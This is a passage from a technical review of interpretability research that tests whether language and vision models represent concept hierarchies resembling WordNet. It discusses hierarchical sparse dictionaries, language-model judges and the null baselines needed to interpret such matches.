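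Park replied that the critique's comparison of "joy" and "sadness" did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one, the cosine between the sadness vector and its difference from the joy vector was 0.68, not the 0 given in the critique's caption. This corrects the comparison but only weakly supports the theory, because two unrelated categories of equal size, built by averaging as above, would give 0.71. Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and said that the paper's second version included a comprehensive set.

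The example also suggests a useful control. The right angle between blegg and its offset appears because the word a contributes to both vectors. A researcher could instead estimate the animal vector from birds, fish and reptiles only, and the mammal vector from mammals, so that the two share no words. For nonsense categories built this way, the dot product of parent and child would be about 0, and the cosine between the parent and the offset would be about −0.71 for categories of equal size. If the model has a general animal direction, the mammal words should still have the same dot product with it as other animals do, and the cosine should stay near 0.

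Later work has reported the same geometry elsewhere in language models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) gives an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child across WordNet pairs and model layers, and about 0 between the parent and the offset. At a cosine of 0.72, the parent's direction accounts for about 52% (0.72²) of the child vector's squared length. But when vectors are averages over overlapping sets of words, as in the blegg example, a nonsense parent with twice as many words as its child gives a cosine of 0.71. The 0.72 should therefore be compared with a baseline whose vectors were built the same way. The geometry may also have a simple source, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear near one another in text.

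### Finding parents in the intermediate layers

Park and colleagues studied only single-token concepts and only the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at intermediate layers and included multi-token names such as Babe Ruth. Their five hierarchies covered locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. In the location hierarchy, 27,971 places are below 263 countries or territories, which are below 22 regions and 5 continents. Much of this data involves relations other than WordNet's is-a links between classes, because a city is part of a country and a particular baseball player is an individual rather than a class.

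For each hierarchy and level, Sakata and colleagues estimated a linear map that approximates how the model gets from a child to its parent:

parent ≈ W × child + b

They ran this map backwards to obtain one direction per parent, such as "part of Japan", and assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They held out whole branches, for example fitting the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

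They also intervened on the model. Given the text "Paris is part of", they subtracted the France direction from the activation on "Paris", added the Germany direction, and counted a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. It compares the maps with a standard linear classifier, which was trained on some of the test data because it can't predict parents missing from its training data.

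| Hierarchy | Correct parent, maps | Correct parent, classifier | Successful interventions, maps | Successful interventions, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

The maps beat the classifier in every hierarchy despite the classifier's advantage. The interventions are the more important result because they can show that a direction affects the model's answer, not just that a researcher can read information from it. Their success varied. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the maps found the correct parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the interventions succeeded. A model can evidently contain enough information to identify a parent without relying on the direction that reveals it.

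Sakata and colleagues conclude that all the models they studied encode concept hierarchies linearly. Their data can't show where a model's hierarchy differs from the human one, because they kept only examples that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. The averages also mix easy and hard choices, since there are at most five options for a region's continent but hundreds for a city's country.

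Each level also has its own map, and nothing makes the levels agree. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps correctly assigned the dolphin to the cetaceans (whales and dolphins), but one level up they assigned it to the fish. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. Even if most of the links are right, links that contradict each other don't form a hierarchy. To check whether the links form one, researchers could count how often the chain of predicted parents is a valid path in the reference taxonomy.

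The maps showed that information about parents occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000 entries. Different hierarchies used different dimensions, but the arrangement of concepts within them was very similar across hierarchies. The human labels alone don't determine these results. If the similarity holds up, these models may have a common way of representing levels of generality, which would be better evidence for a hierarchy of their own than agreement on any single list of species or cities.

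Further training on images seems to change language models' taxonomic knowledge little. Qin and colleagues compared text-only language models with versions trained further on images and text. The image-trained versions often did better on written questions that depend on knowing which things are kinds of others, but their taxonomic knowledge did not differ significantly from that of the text-only versions. Qin and colleagues conclude that the extra training helped the models use knowledge they already had. However, their comparison with WordNet path similarities would miss some changes. Path similarity has no direction, so a model could start to represent "dog" as more general than "corgi" without any change in its score.

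### Dictionaries that learn a tree

All of these studies start from a list of human concepts, so they can only find concepts on that list. Sparse dictionaries don't need such a list, and several groups have trained dictionaries for language models that learn a tree from running text. Two of these architectures have nearly identical names, H-SAE by Muchane and colleagues and HSAE by Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) in *From Atoms to Trees*.

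Muchane and colleagues modelled their design on the geometry that Park and colleagues described. Each top-level feature stands for a general concept, such as dog, and its small attached SAE is meant to represent the corners of that concept's polytope, in this case the breeds. They trained the whole SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected on Wikipedia text in many languages. The loss also includes a term for how well the top-level features alone reconstruct the input, so that a parent has to represent something itself and doesn't just switch on its children.

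The evidence that this produces a semantic hierarchy is mostly examples. A marriage feature has sub-features for engagement, divorce and marriage itself. An airport feature has sub-features for US airports, airport size and the word "airport", and a feature for the San Francisco Bay Area has one for Stanford. These families are easy to understand, but few of the links are is-a links. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage and Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area, so both links would fail a strict comparison with WordNet.

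Muchane and colleagues also ran two systematic tests. Their dictionary had less absorption than an ordinary one on the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption. They then translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary dictionary. Both tests measure the quality of individual features, so a dictionary could pass them even if its child features were attached to the wrong parents. This is a real possibility, because Grandien and colleagues found that on images this architecture's child features were almost always less specific than their parents.

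Luo and colleagues train four dictionaries of increasing size together, from 2,048 to 16,384 features. Each feature takes as its parent the feature in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of features with the weakest match have no parent. The researchers update these assignments every 5,000 training steps, and between updates the loss penalises any difference between what a parent contributes to the reconstruction and what its children contribute together:

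‖parent's contribution − Σ children's contributions‖²

During training they also replace some parents at random with the sum of their children, so that the two become interchangeable.

"Child" therefore means something different here. In Muchane and colleagues' design, a corgi activates a dog feature plus a feature for what distinguishes corgis. In Luo and colleagues' design, the corgi feature replaces the dog feature in a finer dictionary, so it has to include the dog direction. The lower levels of Luo and colleagues' tree are the features produced by feature splitting, which can look like a defect.

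A parent feature does not have to fire when its child does, so their co-activation is evidence about this dictionary. The table compares this dictionary's tree with trees built the same way from separately trained dictionaries.

| Model and layer | Parent fires when child fires, HSAE | Parent fires when child fires, separate dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
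| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

HSAE does better in every row, though its loss directly encourages this. Even in Gemma, the parent is inactive 20% to 25% of the times its children fire, so an average pair would not count as parent and child under the 90% rule that Grandien and colleagues use. In Qwen3-4B, the parent is inactive about two-thirds of the times its children fire. This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' conclusion that their method recovers structured taxonomies regardless of the model. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the remaining misalignments come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

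Their examples are as readable as those of Muchane and colleagues. A general time feature divides into one for the scale of days and one for longer periods. The day-scale feature divides again into features for "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as mornings. One child of the longer-period feature responds to adverbs, which WordNet doesn't arrange into a hierarchy, so a comparison with WordNet would have to leave that feature out.

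The next table sets both designs beside the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues.

| Dictionary | How a feature gets its parent | Can a child fire without its parent? | Evidence for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Fixed by the architecture | No | Examples, absorption, overlap between languages |
| HSAE | Most similar encoder direction in the next smaller dictionary | Yes | Examples, co-activation, a language-model judge |
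| Tree SAE | Assigned during training, partly by reconstruction error | No | Examples, alignment with a classifier's direction |

None of the main experiments in the three papers scores a tree against WordNet or any other curated taxonomy. The connection with WordNet is indirect at best, since H-SAE borrows a geometry that Park and colleagues tested on WordNet concepts, using directions estimated from WordNet. Zhang and colleagues' score comes closest to a direct test of a language-model dictionary. It uses WordNet families to check whether a dictionary represents a family's shared direction, but it doesn't score the links of a learned tree.

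### A time feature with a political child

Without a reference taxonomy, a tree's links need some other test, and co-activation isn't enough. In a dictionary that Cao and colleagues trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, co-activation correctly linked a feature for time to a child feature for Monday, but it also linked the time feature to a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat".

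Weighting each input by how strongly the child fires, as Grandien and colleagues do, wouldn't remove the political child, because it fires strongly on the names of the parties while the parent fires weakly.

Their second condition, which they call the reconstruction condition, gives each pair a score. Let d* be the direction of the classifier trained on the child's inputs, and d_p and d_c the decoder directions of parent and child. The score is

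min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

All the directions have length 1. Taking the minimum means a pair scores well only if both features point towards the concept. Monday's direction has a large component along the time feature, so the score is high. The direction for political parties has almost none, so the score is low even though the political feature matches its concept well.

A moderate score can indicate a good pair, because the score has an upper limit. Cao and colleagues find that parent and child directions are nearly perpendicular. For two perpendicular directions, the squares of their dot products with d* add up to at most 1, so the smaller dot product can't exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

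The reconstruction condition also fails when used alone. For the Monday feature, the classifier's direction was closer to a feature that fires on "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time feature. That feature seems to respond to numerical prefixes, as in "monorail" or "polygon", and is related to Monday only by spelling. Requiring co-activation as well rules it out, because it doesn't always fire when the Monday feature does.

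Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries by sampling 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each and training a classifier for each candidate child. They counted a pair as hierarchical if both features were among the five most closely aligned with the classifier's direction. Tree SAE produced substantially more such pairs than ordinary, nested and matching pursuit dictionaries. Within Tree SAE, links in the tree met this criterion slightly more often than links from co-activation.

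Part of this advantage comes from how Tree SAE is trained. It has to reconstruct the input from the parents alone and then again with their children added, and Cao and colleagues prove that this pushes a parent towards its child's concept. Their proof considers a single parent and child, and it also allows the parent to learn the child's concept itself and stop being general. A test that measures only alignment with the child would give such a parent a very high score.

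Their measurements also bear on the theory of Park and colleagues. Among pairs with perfect co-activation, the average absolute dot product between parent and child was 0.044 in Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary dictionary. For random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.03. The ordinary dictionary's pairs were nearly perpendicular even though they had passed only the co-activation test, which accepts false parents. A right angle between a parent and what its child adds therefore doesn't help distinguish the Monday feature from the political one.

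### Language models as judges

The classifier test compares directions, so it doesn't show whether a person would recognise the link between two features. To estimate this with a language model, Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 parent-child pairs and, for each feature, collected ten of the passages that activated it most strongly and five others chosen in proportion to activation. They highlighted the activating tokens, gave the passages to Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, and asked whether the two features had a parent-child relationship. The model had to answer yes or no and state its confidence. It answered yes significantly more often for HSAE than for the trees built from separately trained dictionaries.

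This method avoids several problems with WordNet. The judge reads each word in context, so it can usually tell whether "case" means a legal case or a suitcase, and it can assess features for adverbs, phrases and company names that have no synset. Nobody has to match features to nodes first, either.

Using a language model to judge the feature pairs still compares them with a human taxonomy. The instructions define a child as a feature whose concept is "a subset or a more specific version" of the parent's. The judging model learned which concepts are more specific than others from text that people wrote, including dictionaries, encyclopedias and probably WordNet itself. When it places "biology" under "science", it reproduces how people classify the subject. Its only evidence of how Gemma processes either word is the passages on which two dictionary features fired.

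The judge differs from WordNet mainly in having a broader taxonomy that no one can inspect. In the earlier example of six plants, each reference penalised one of the two features, either the one for trees or the one for flowering plants. A capable judge would probably accept both, since its taxonomy covers gardening as well as botany. If the model under study grouped pine with tulip for some consistent reason that people have never named, the judge would classify the two lists of passages as unrelated, and a check against WordNet would give the same result.

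The judge's scores may also be too high. Stanford could pass as a more specific version of the Bay Area, and with only fifteen passages per feature, a shared topic can look like a hierarchy. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the judge which feature is the parent, so a tree with every link reversed could get the same score. Muchane and colleagues avoided general-purpose automatic scoring because earlier work had found it misleading, particularly for abstract features. Parents are the most abstract features in a tree, so the judge may be least reliable on the features that matter most to the hierarchy.

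Researchers could measure these errors by giving the judge pairs with known answers, such as true WordNet pairs, the same pairs in reverse, siblings and random pairs. Suppose it accepts 90% of true pairs and 30% of unrelated ones. If it then accepts 60% of the links in a learned tree, about half of the tree's links are likely to be genuine, because (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 0.5. This check would also show how closely the judge's own hierarchy follows WordNet's, which its yes-or-no answers alone don't show.

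## Why a match does not show that the hierarchy is the model's own

A match with WordNet can come from luck, patterns in the inputs, the design of the dictionary, or the network's architecture before any training. Each explanation needs its own null baseline, which is the agreement score that remains after a researcher removes the structure under test, because a score far above one baseline can be equal to another. Random pairs of features, which researchers could use to calibrate a language-model judge, provide one kind of null baseline.

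### Chance and selection

Olson and colleagues found 90 features in DINOv2 that fire on several ImageNet classes and fill a WordNet category exactly. The earlier estimate of at most 12 lucky matches assumed the largest possible number of two-class categories. Suppose instead that 100 synsets have exactly two ImageNet classes below them, which is an assumption but a more plausible one. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so a feature that fires on two random classes has about 1 chance in 5,000 of filling a category. If every feature in the dictionary did this, the expected number of matches would be

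12,288 × 100 / 499,500 ≈ 2.5

A match would be impressive for a feature chosen in advance if the odds of it happening by chance were 1 in 5,000. But among 12,288 features, two or three would match even if they all fired at random, and a paper that showed only those would look persuasive. Searching in more places produces more chance matches. Olson and colleagues plotted four layers, which would yield about ten on the same assumptions.

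Assuming that every feature fires on exactly two classes is less artificial than it may seem, because raising the firing threshold can shrink a set of 40 classes to two. A researcher who picks the best threshold for each feature therefore gives nearly every feature a chance to match a two-class category. Fixing one threshold in advance for the whole dictionary removes most of those chances.

Features almost never match larger categories by chance. If another 100 synsets had exactly three classes each, the expected number of chance matches would be 0.007, because there are about 166 million ways to choose three classes. ImageNet has five shark and ray classes, and a random set of five classes would match them exactly about once in 8 trillion draws. A feature that matches that category is therefore much better evidence against chance than one that matches "whale", which has two classes. It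 would help if studies listed their matches by category size.

Shuffling the labels avoids most of these assumptions. Researchers can randomly reassign the 1,000 class names to the leaves of the ImageNet hierarchy, count the features with full coverage, and repeat this thousands of times. Each shuffle preserves the number of classes on which each feature fires, and also the overlap between features, which the formula ignores. Suppose the dictionary contained about 410 different features in 30 copies each. The average number of lucky matches would still be 2.5, but about 92% of shuffles would produce none and the rest would produce 30 or more, so thirty matches could be luck. Ninety matches would require three sets of copies to match at once, which would happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles, so chance remains a poor explanation for the result.

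### Classes that look alike

Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat because classes that are close together in WordNet also tend to look alike, as Grandien and colleagues found when they scored the ImageNet hierarchy. Shuffling produces categories that mix corgis with teapots, so almost any feature that responds to a shape or a texture will match the WordNet categories better than the shuffled ones.

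A dictionary that detected only resemblance between classes could beat shuffled labels by a factor of 40 or more. Suppose each feature fires on one random class and on the class that looks most like it. The 100 two-class synsets contain 200 classes, so the random class is one of those 200 for about a fifth of the features, roughly 2,460. If the class that looks most like it is the other member of the synset only 4% of the time, 98 features reach full coverage, more than the 90 in DINOv2. The real percentage is probably much higher, since the class that looks most like a grey whale may well be the killer whale.

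A group of look-alikes can match a category on some inputs and differ from it on others. In one hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues inferred from CLIP, the bird feature sits above various kinds of bird and also above angels, probably because angels have wings and feathers. ImageNet has no class for angels, so a test on ImageNet couldn't distinguish a feature for birds from a feature for feathered wings.

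A fairer null preserves appearance and removes only the taxonomy. For each feature that fires on n classes, a researcher could pick one of those classes, add the n − 1 classes that look most like it as substitutes, and check whether this set fills a WordNet category. Likeness is hard to measure, though. Colour and texture statistics are crude, so the features would outperform the substitutes too easily. If the measure came from DINOv2 itself, the substitutes would reflect any hierarchy the model has, and even a genuine hierarchy might fail the test. Reporting both results would at least show the range within which the true comparison lies.

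### What word counts alone can produce

Text has a similar problem, since related words tend to appear near one another. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026), Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart worked out how much of WordNet's hierarchy would appear in word vectors that reflected only which words occur together.

They started with the text of the English Wikipedia and removed every word that isn't among WordNet's nouns. They then counted how often each pair of the remaining words occurred within 16 places of each other in an article, giving closer pairs more weight. For words i and j, they calculated

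Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of all co-occurrences made up by i and j, and PᵢPⱼ is the share expected if words were scattered at random. M is 0 when two words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2.

To measure distances in WordNet, they kept 11,735 synsets, each represented by one word that is a single token for Google's Gemma 2B. When a synset had several parents, they kept the one on the longest route to the root. They then averaged M over pairs of synsets at each distance. The average fell steeply, close to the curve

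f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links between two synsets. The table translates this curve into how often two words occur together relative to chance.

| Links apart | Example | M on the fitted curve | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal, bird | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

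Nava and Wyart found that co-occurrence still fell with distance when they compared only pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth. Without this check, the decline might have occurred because closer pairs share a more specific ancestor, and words on a specific topic tend to occur together.

These counts determine the geometry of word vectors. Word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a vector, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M, at least in a simplified version that researchers can analyse exactly. Nava and Wyart therefore built their vectors directly from M and examined the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Each component gives every word a positive or negative weight. A component is strong when words with the same sign often occur together and words with opposite signs rarely do.

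Their example is a tree of seven words, with "organism" above "plant" and "animal", "plant" above "flower" and "tree", and "animal" above "bird" and "fish". Consider a pattern that gives +1 to the three animal words, −1 to the three plant words and 0 to "organism". The support that "bird" receives from this pattern is

f(0) + f(1) + f(2) − f(3) − 2f(4) = 2.63

The terms stand for "bird" itself, "animal", "fish", "plant", and the pair "flower" and "tree". A narrower pattern with +1 on "bird" and −1 on "fish" gives "bird" support of only f(0) − f(2) = 1.80. The broad split is stronger because more words reinforce it. Calculating all seven components from the fitted curve gives these strengths:

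| Component | Strength |
|---|---|
| All seven words share a sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Three remaining patterns | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

After the component that all the words share, the splits run from coarse to fine, as the taxonomy does. Nava and Wyart prove that in any complete binary tree, a split higher up is at least as strong as the splits below it, provided that M is positive and falls with distance. So the hierarchical arrangement requires only pairwise counts that fall with distance in the tree, and no rule that birds are animals.

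### Testing the prediction on WordNet

WordNet is not a binary tree, so Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees from it, each with a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. Only 21 synsets had enough descendants with eligible words to serve as a root, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each. This makes the test cleaner than one on all of WordNet, because synsets with one or three children never appear with their original branching.

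For each tree they compared the strongest k components predicted by the theory with the strongest k in the real vectors. The score is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²

where the columns of U and V are the real and predicted components. The score is 1 when the two sets of components span the same space, and on average k/15 when the real ones point in random directions. Comparing whole sets avoids a problem with ties. Since flower against tree and bird against fish are equally strong in theory, real vectors may mix them, and a comparison one component at a time would count that as an error. To summarise a tree, Nava and Wyart added up g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15. This sum averages 0 for random directions and is 7 for a perfect match.

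Two shuffles served as null baselines. The global shuffle reassigns vectors among all the eligible words, so the place for "bird" might hold the vector for "treaty". The resulting 15 unrelated vectors have no particular structure, and any group of words on a common topic should beat them. The stricter within-tree shuffle keeps the same 15 vectors but scrambles their positions, so "organism" might take the place of "fish". Sharing a topic isn't enough to beat this null, because the shuffled vectors share it too.

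The within-tree shuffle is less able to detect the hierarchy if all the vectors share a large common component, as raw vectors from language models often do. Any arrangement of the vectors will then match the strongest predicted component, in which all 15 words have the same sign, so the shuffled score will be high. Subtracting the average vector over the whole vocabulary reduces this effect, and Nava and Wyart did so for the vectors they took from language models.

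The word2vec vectors matched the predicted components better than either shuffle did, and so did Gemma's output vectors, which it uses to score possible next words. Nava and Wyart plot these scores without tabulating them, so they firmly support only the ranking of real above shuffled vectors, not a precise effect size. With smaller trees of seven synsets, 144 roots were available, and the real vectors scored higher than the within-tree shuffle for most of them. The pattern held with a different curve that, like the fitted one, falls with distance.

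The match was much weaker inside the language models. When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal", the middle-layer activations still beat both shuffles, but by less than the output vectors did. Researchers usually train sparse dictionaries on intermediate activations like these, so the word-count explanation is less secure for dictionary features than for output vectors. Single words are an unusual input, and the match might be stronger or weaker in running text.

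### The right-angle test again

Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' right-angle test on Gemma and on vectors from their own theory, which is based on co-occurrence. In both, the offset from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not when the parent was chosen at random. They conclude that the right angles need not be evidence of a mechanism for hierarchy, since the vectors from the co-occurrence theory have them too.

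This comparison is less conclusive than it sounds because the theoretical vectors do not come from the Wikipedia counts. Nava and Wyart built them by applying the fitted curve to distances in WordNet, so the vectors already encoded the tree, and the text contributed only the curve's two constants. The test shows that a geometry based on tree distance produces right angles, but running it on the vectors from Wikipedia would test more directly what word counts produce.

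The random-parent baseline is also a problem. A true parent category contains all of its child's words, while a random one usually contains none of them, and shared words alone push the angle between the parent and the offset towards 90 degrees. In the earlier example of nonsense categories, every word vector is at right angles to every other. Suppose a nonsense parent has twice as many words as its child, and each category's vector is the average of a separate 70% sample of its words, the sampling rate in this test. The cosine between the parent and the offset is then about −0.24, compared with about −0.58 for a random parent of the same size. Nonsense categories would therefore also beat the random-parent baseline.

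Nava and Wyart also ran a better null test, which keeps the categories the same but shuffles the vectors among the words, so the categories still share the same words. In both Gemma and the theoretical vectors, the unshuffled vectors were still closer to right angles than the shuffled ones, so real categories have something that nonsense categories lack.

### Can structure from the data belong to the model?

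In Nava and Wyart's reading, the hierarchical arrangement of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." This is a claim about how the arrangement arose, and it doesn't show that the hierarchy isn't the model's own. A language model learns everything from its data, including grammar, which it plainly uses. The definition adopted at the start requires a hierarchy to recur across dictionaries and to shape the model's behaviour, and a hierarchy that came from word counts could do both.

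However, the result does remove one argument for the hierarchy, that a network would be unlikely to arrange its concepts like WordNet unless it had built a taxonomy to reason with. Word2vec vectors are only a compressed table of word counts, yet they have a similar arrangement. The arrangement is therefore expected whether or not a language model reasons with a taxonomy, so finding it can't settle the question.

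However, the theory covers word2vec, and Nava and Wyart acknowledge that extending it to transformer training remains a challenge. Gemma's output vectors fit a pattern that word counts would produce, but the pattern may have a different cause in Gemma.

Word pairs on which the two explanations disagree would help to separate them. "Doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, but neither is a kind of the other. A corgi is a carnivore, but the two words rarely appear in the same paragraph. The theory uses the average co-occurrence at each distance and treats such exceptions as noise. A researcher could instead test whether WordNet distance still predicts the similarity of a model's vectors after accounting for each pair's actual co-occurrence count. If it does, the model's arrangement follows the taxonomy more closely than the word counts in its text do. If it doesn't, co-occurrence fully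 explains the match, and only tests of behaviour could show that the model uses the arrangement.

### Structure that comes from the method

A dictionary whose design contains a tree will do well on some tests before training begins. In the version of the imposed tree that Grandien and colleagues trained, 32 of the 361 parent features fire on each image, and a child can fire only if its parent does. Suppose a researcher compares this tree with a scrambled copy in which the children are moved to random parents. When a child fires, its parent is always active in the original tree but active only about 9% of the time in the scrambled one, since 32 is about 9% of 361. The original tree's score is therefore about 11 times as high, and it would be even if every feature were meaningless.

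When a dictionary's design imposes a hierarchy, the right null is to retrain that design on inputs without any hierarchy, rather than to scramble the finished tree. Such inputs can be made by shuffling each entry of the activation vectors separately across images, which keeps each entry's range of values but destroys the relations between entries. Any score that stays high on these inputs comes from the design.

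Null scores can also depend on the shape of the graph. One of Grandien and colleagues' scores, refinement frequency, records how often at least one child fires when the parent does. If all 6,144 features fired independently and equally often, with 64 active at a time, a parent with n children would score

1 − (1 − 64/6,144)ⁿ

In the ordinary dictionary's graph for CLIP, the average family has 13.4 children and a chance score of about 13%. In the ordinary dictionary's graph for Gemma, the average family has 58 children and a chance score of about 46%. These figures are rough because real features don't fire independently, but they show that a large family can look well refined just because of its size.

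Grandien and colleagues do provide chance levels for several other scores, and their sibling similarity figures show why each dictionary needs its own chance level. For CLIP, the average similarity between features is 0.61 in the ordinary dictionary and 0.85 in the imposed tree. A sibling similarity of 0.8 would therefore be above average in the ordinary dictionary but below average in the imposed tree.

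A taxonomy can also influence a dictionary through the training settings. Pach and colleagues, for example, took their nested dictionary's group sizes from the iNaturalist species tree. Elsewhere in their paper, they use a general rule that each level adds roughly twice as many features as the one before. A natural control would be a 1,536-feature dictionary trained with that rule, which gives group sizes of 96, 288, 672 and 1,536.

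The comparison with the species tree also needs a null in which the species names are shuffled. Two photographs of the same species still meet at the species level after the shuffle, at depth 7 in a tree that runs from kingdom to species. If half the pairs among a feature's 16 strongest images show the same species, those pairs add 3.5 to its average ancestor depth, however the species are arranged in the tree. In the real data, the average depth at the most specific level was 4.06. Because later features are narrower, part of the rise in depth from one level to the next could therefore survive the shuffle. Only the gap between the real and shuffled trees reflects relations between different species.

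The way features are named can also build WordNet's hierarchy into the result. Suppose researchers name a group of features by looking up the lowest common ancestor of its members' names in WordNet. A group that contains corgi and poodle becomes "dog", and a group that contains corgi and taxi becomes "whole", a very general synset that covers both living things and artifacts. Every parent named this way is above its children in WordNet, even if the group was drawn at random, so 100% precision on these links would reflect only the naming rule. To avoid this, a researcher could match each feature to a synset using only the inputs on which that feature fires, then compare the links.

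CLIP's "pool" feature suggests a subtler version of the problem in models trained on captions. CLIP's agreement with WordNet may come from their shared English vocabulary. DINOv2 learned without captions, so a category that appears in both CLIP and DINOv2 is less likely to depend on English words.

### Untrained networks

The remaining explanation is that a network's architecture, fed with ordinary inputs, produces features that look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and they used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse dictionaries on activations from five versions of these models:

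| Version | What differs from the ordinary model | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything the model learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random weights except in the vectors for input and output tokens | The learned word vectors |
| Fully re-randomised | All weights random, with the average and spread of the trained ones | The scale of the weights |
| Step 0 | The weights as they were before training began | The architecture and the original random start |
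| Noise control | The trained model receives a fresh random vector at every position in place of each token's own | The learned weights, but no consistent input |

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each dictionary and scored them with a language model as a judge. For each feature, the judge read passages on which the feature fired and wrote an explanation. It then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and used the explanation to decide which highlights were correct. The score measured how well the judge separated correct highlights from incorrect ones.

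In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. In the smallest models, the trained version did clearly better, which fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores alone do not guarantee that a dictionary has found something the model learned to compute.

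Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomised ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens, which measures how widely the activation spreads. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, so many of their features responded to one or a few tokens.

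A feature that fires only on "corgi" matches WordNet's synset for corgi perfectly, so a dictionary trained on a random network could match thousands of specific synsets. A feature for dogs has to fire on "corgi", "poodle" and "beagle", so an untrained network should fall behind a trained one on general synsets. A study that reports only the total number of matched synsets would hide that difference.

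The randomised control needs weights of the same scale as the trained model's. When Heap and colleagues matched the scale, the randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 version did, probably because the size of the weights affects how activations grow through the layers. A trained model may easily outperform a control with the wrong scale for reasons unrelated to concepts.

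Whether to keep the trained word vectors when randomising the model depends on what the comparison should test. If they stay, the randomised network starts with any WordNet-like arrangement they gained in training, and its random layers may pass some of it on. Comparing the trained model with this version tests what the later layers learned, while comparing it with a fully randomised version tests what training as a whole contributed.

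Even the fully randomised version might not score zero against WordNet. A transformer's attention layers mix each token's activation with those of earlier tokens, even with random weights. Words that occur in similar contexts can therefore have somewhat similar average activations, so word co-occurrence could still affect the score. That would be a reason to report the random network's score instead of assuming it is zero.

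Researchers could run the same control on image models, where it would also help with look-alikes, since a random network still passes on some information about colour and texture. For DINOv2, however, the control could be too easy to beat, because the class token holds almost no information about the picture in the early layers, even in the trained model. If the class token of a random DINOv2 is just as uninformative, its dictionary will match nothing, and beating it will not show that the trained model has a hierarchy. Averaging the image's patch vectors would make the comparison fairer.

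### The nulls in order of strength

The list orders the nulls by the strength of the claim they support, from weakest to strongest. Beating a null further down doesn't guarantee beating those above it. For example, an imposed tree could outperform word counts because its design copied the taxonomy. A study should therefore run every null that applies to it and report the gap for each.

1. **Labels shuffled across the whole taxonomy.** A score above this null justifies saying that the features' groups are related to the taxonomy in some way. Features that respond to a shape or a topic will usually pass.
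2. **Labels shuffled within a family.** Here the same concepts stay together and only their positions change. Beating this null justifies saying that the vectors or features reflect where concepts sit within the family, beyond the fact that they share a topic.
3. **The same dictionary design without the taxonomy.** Depending on the study, this means generic group sizes, inputs with their structure destroyed, or names chosen without WordNet. Beating it justifies attributing the match to the activations, though they may owe it entirely to the inputs.
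4. **An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs, and weights of the same scale.** Beating it justifies saying that training produced the match. What the network learned may still be no more than which words occur together or which things look alike.
5. **Simple statistics of the data.** For text, these are word counts, and for images, groups of look-alikes. Beating them justifies saying that the model's representations follow the taxonomy more closely than those statistics do. A model that only equals them may still use the hierarchy it learned, and only an intervention on its activations can show whether it does.

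## Why a model's own hierarchy need not match a human one

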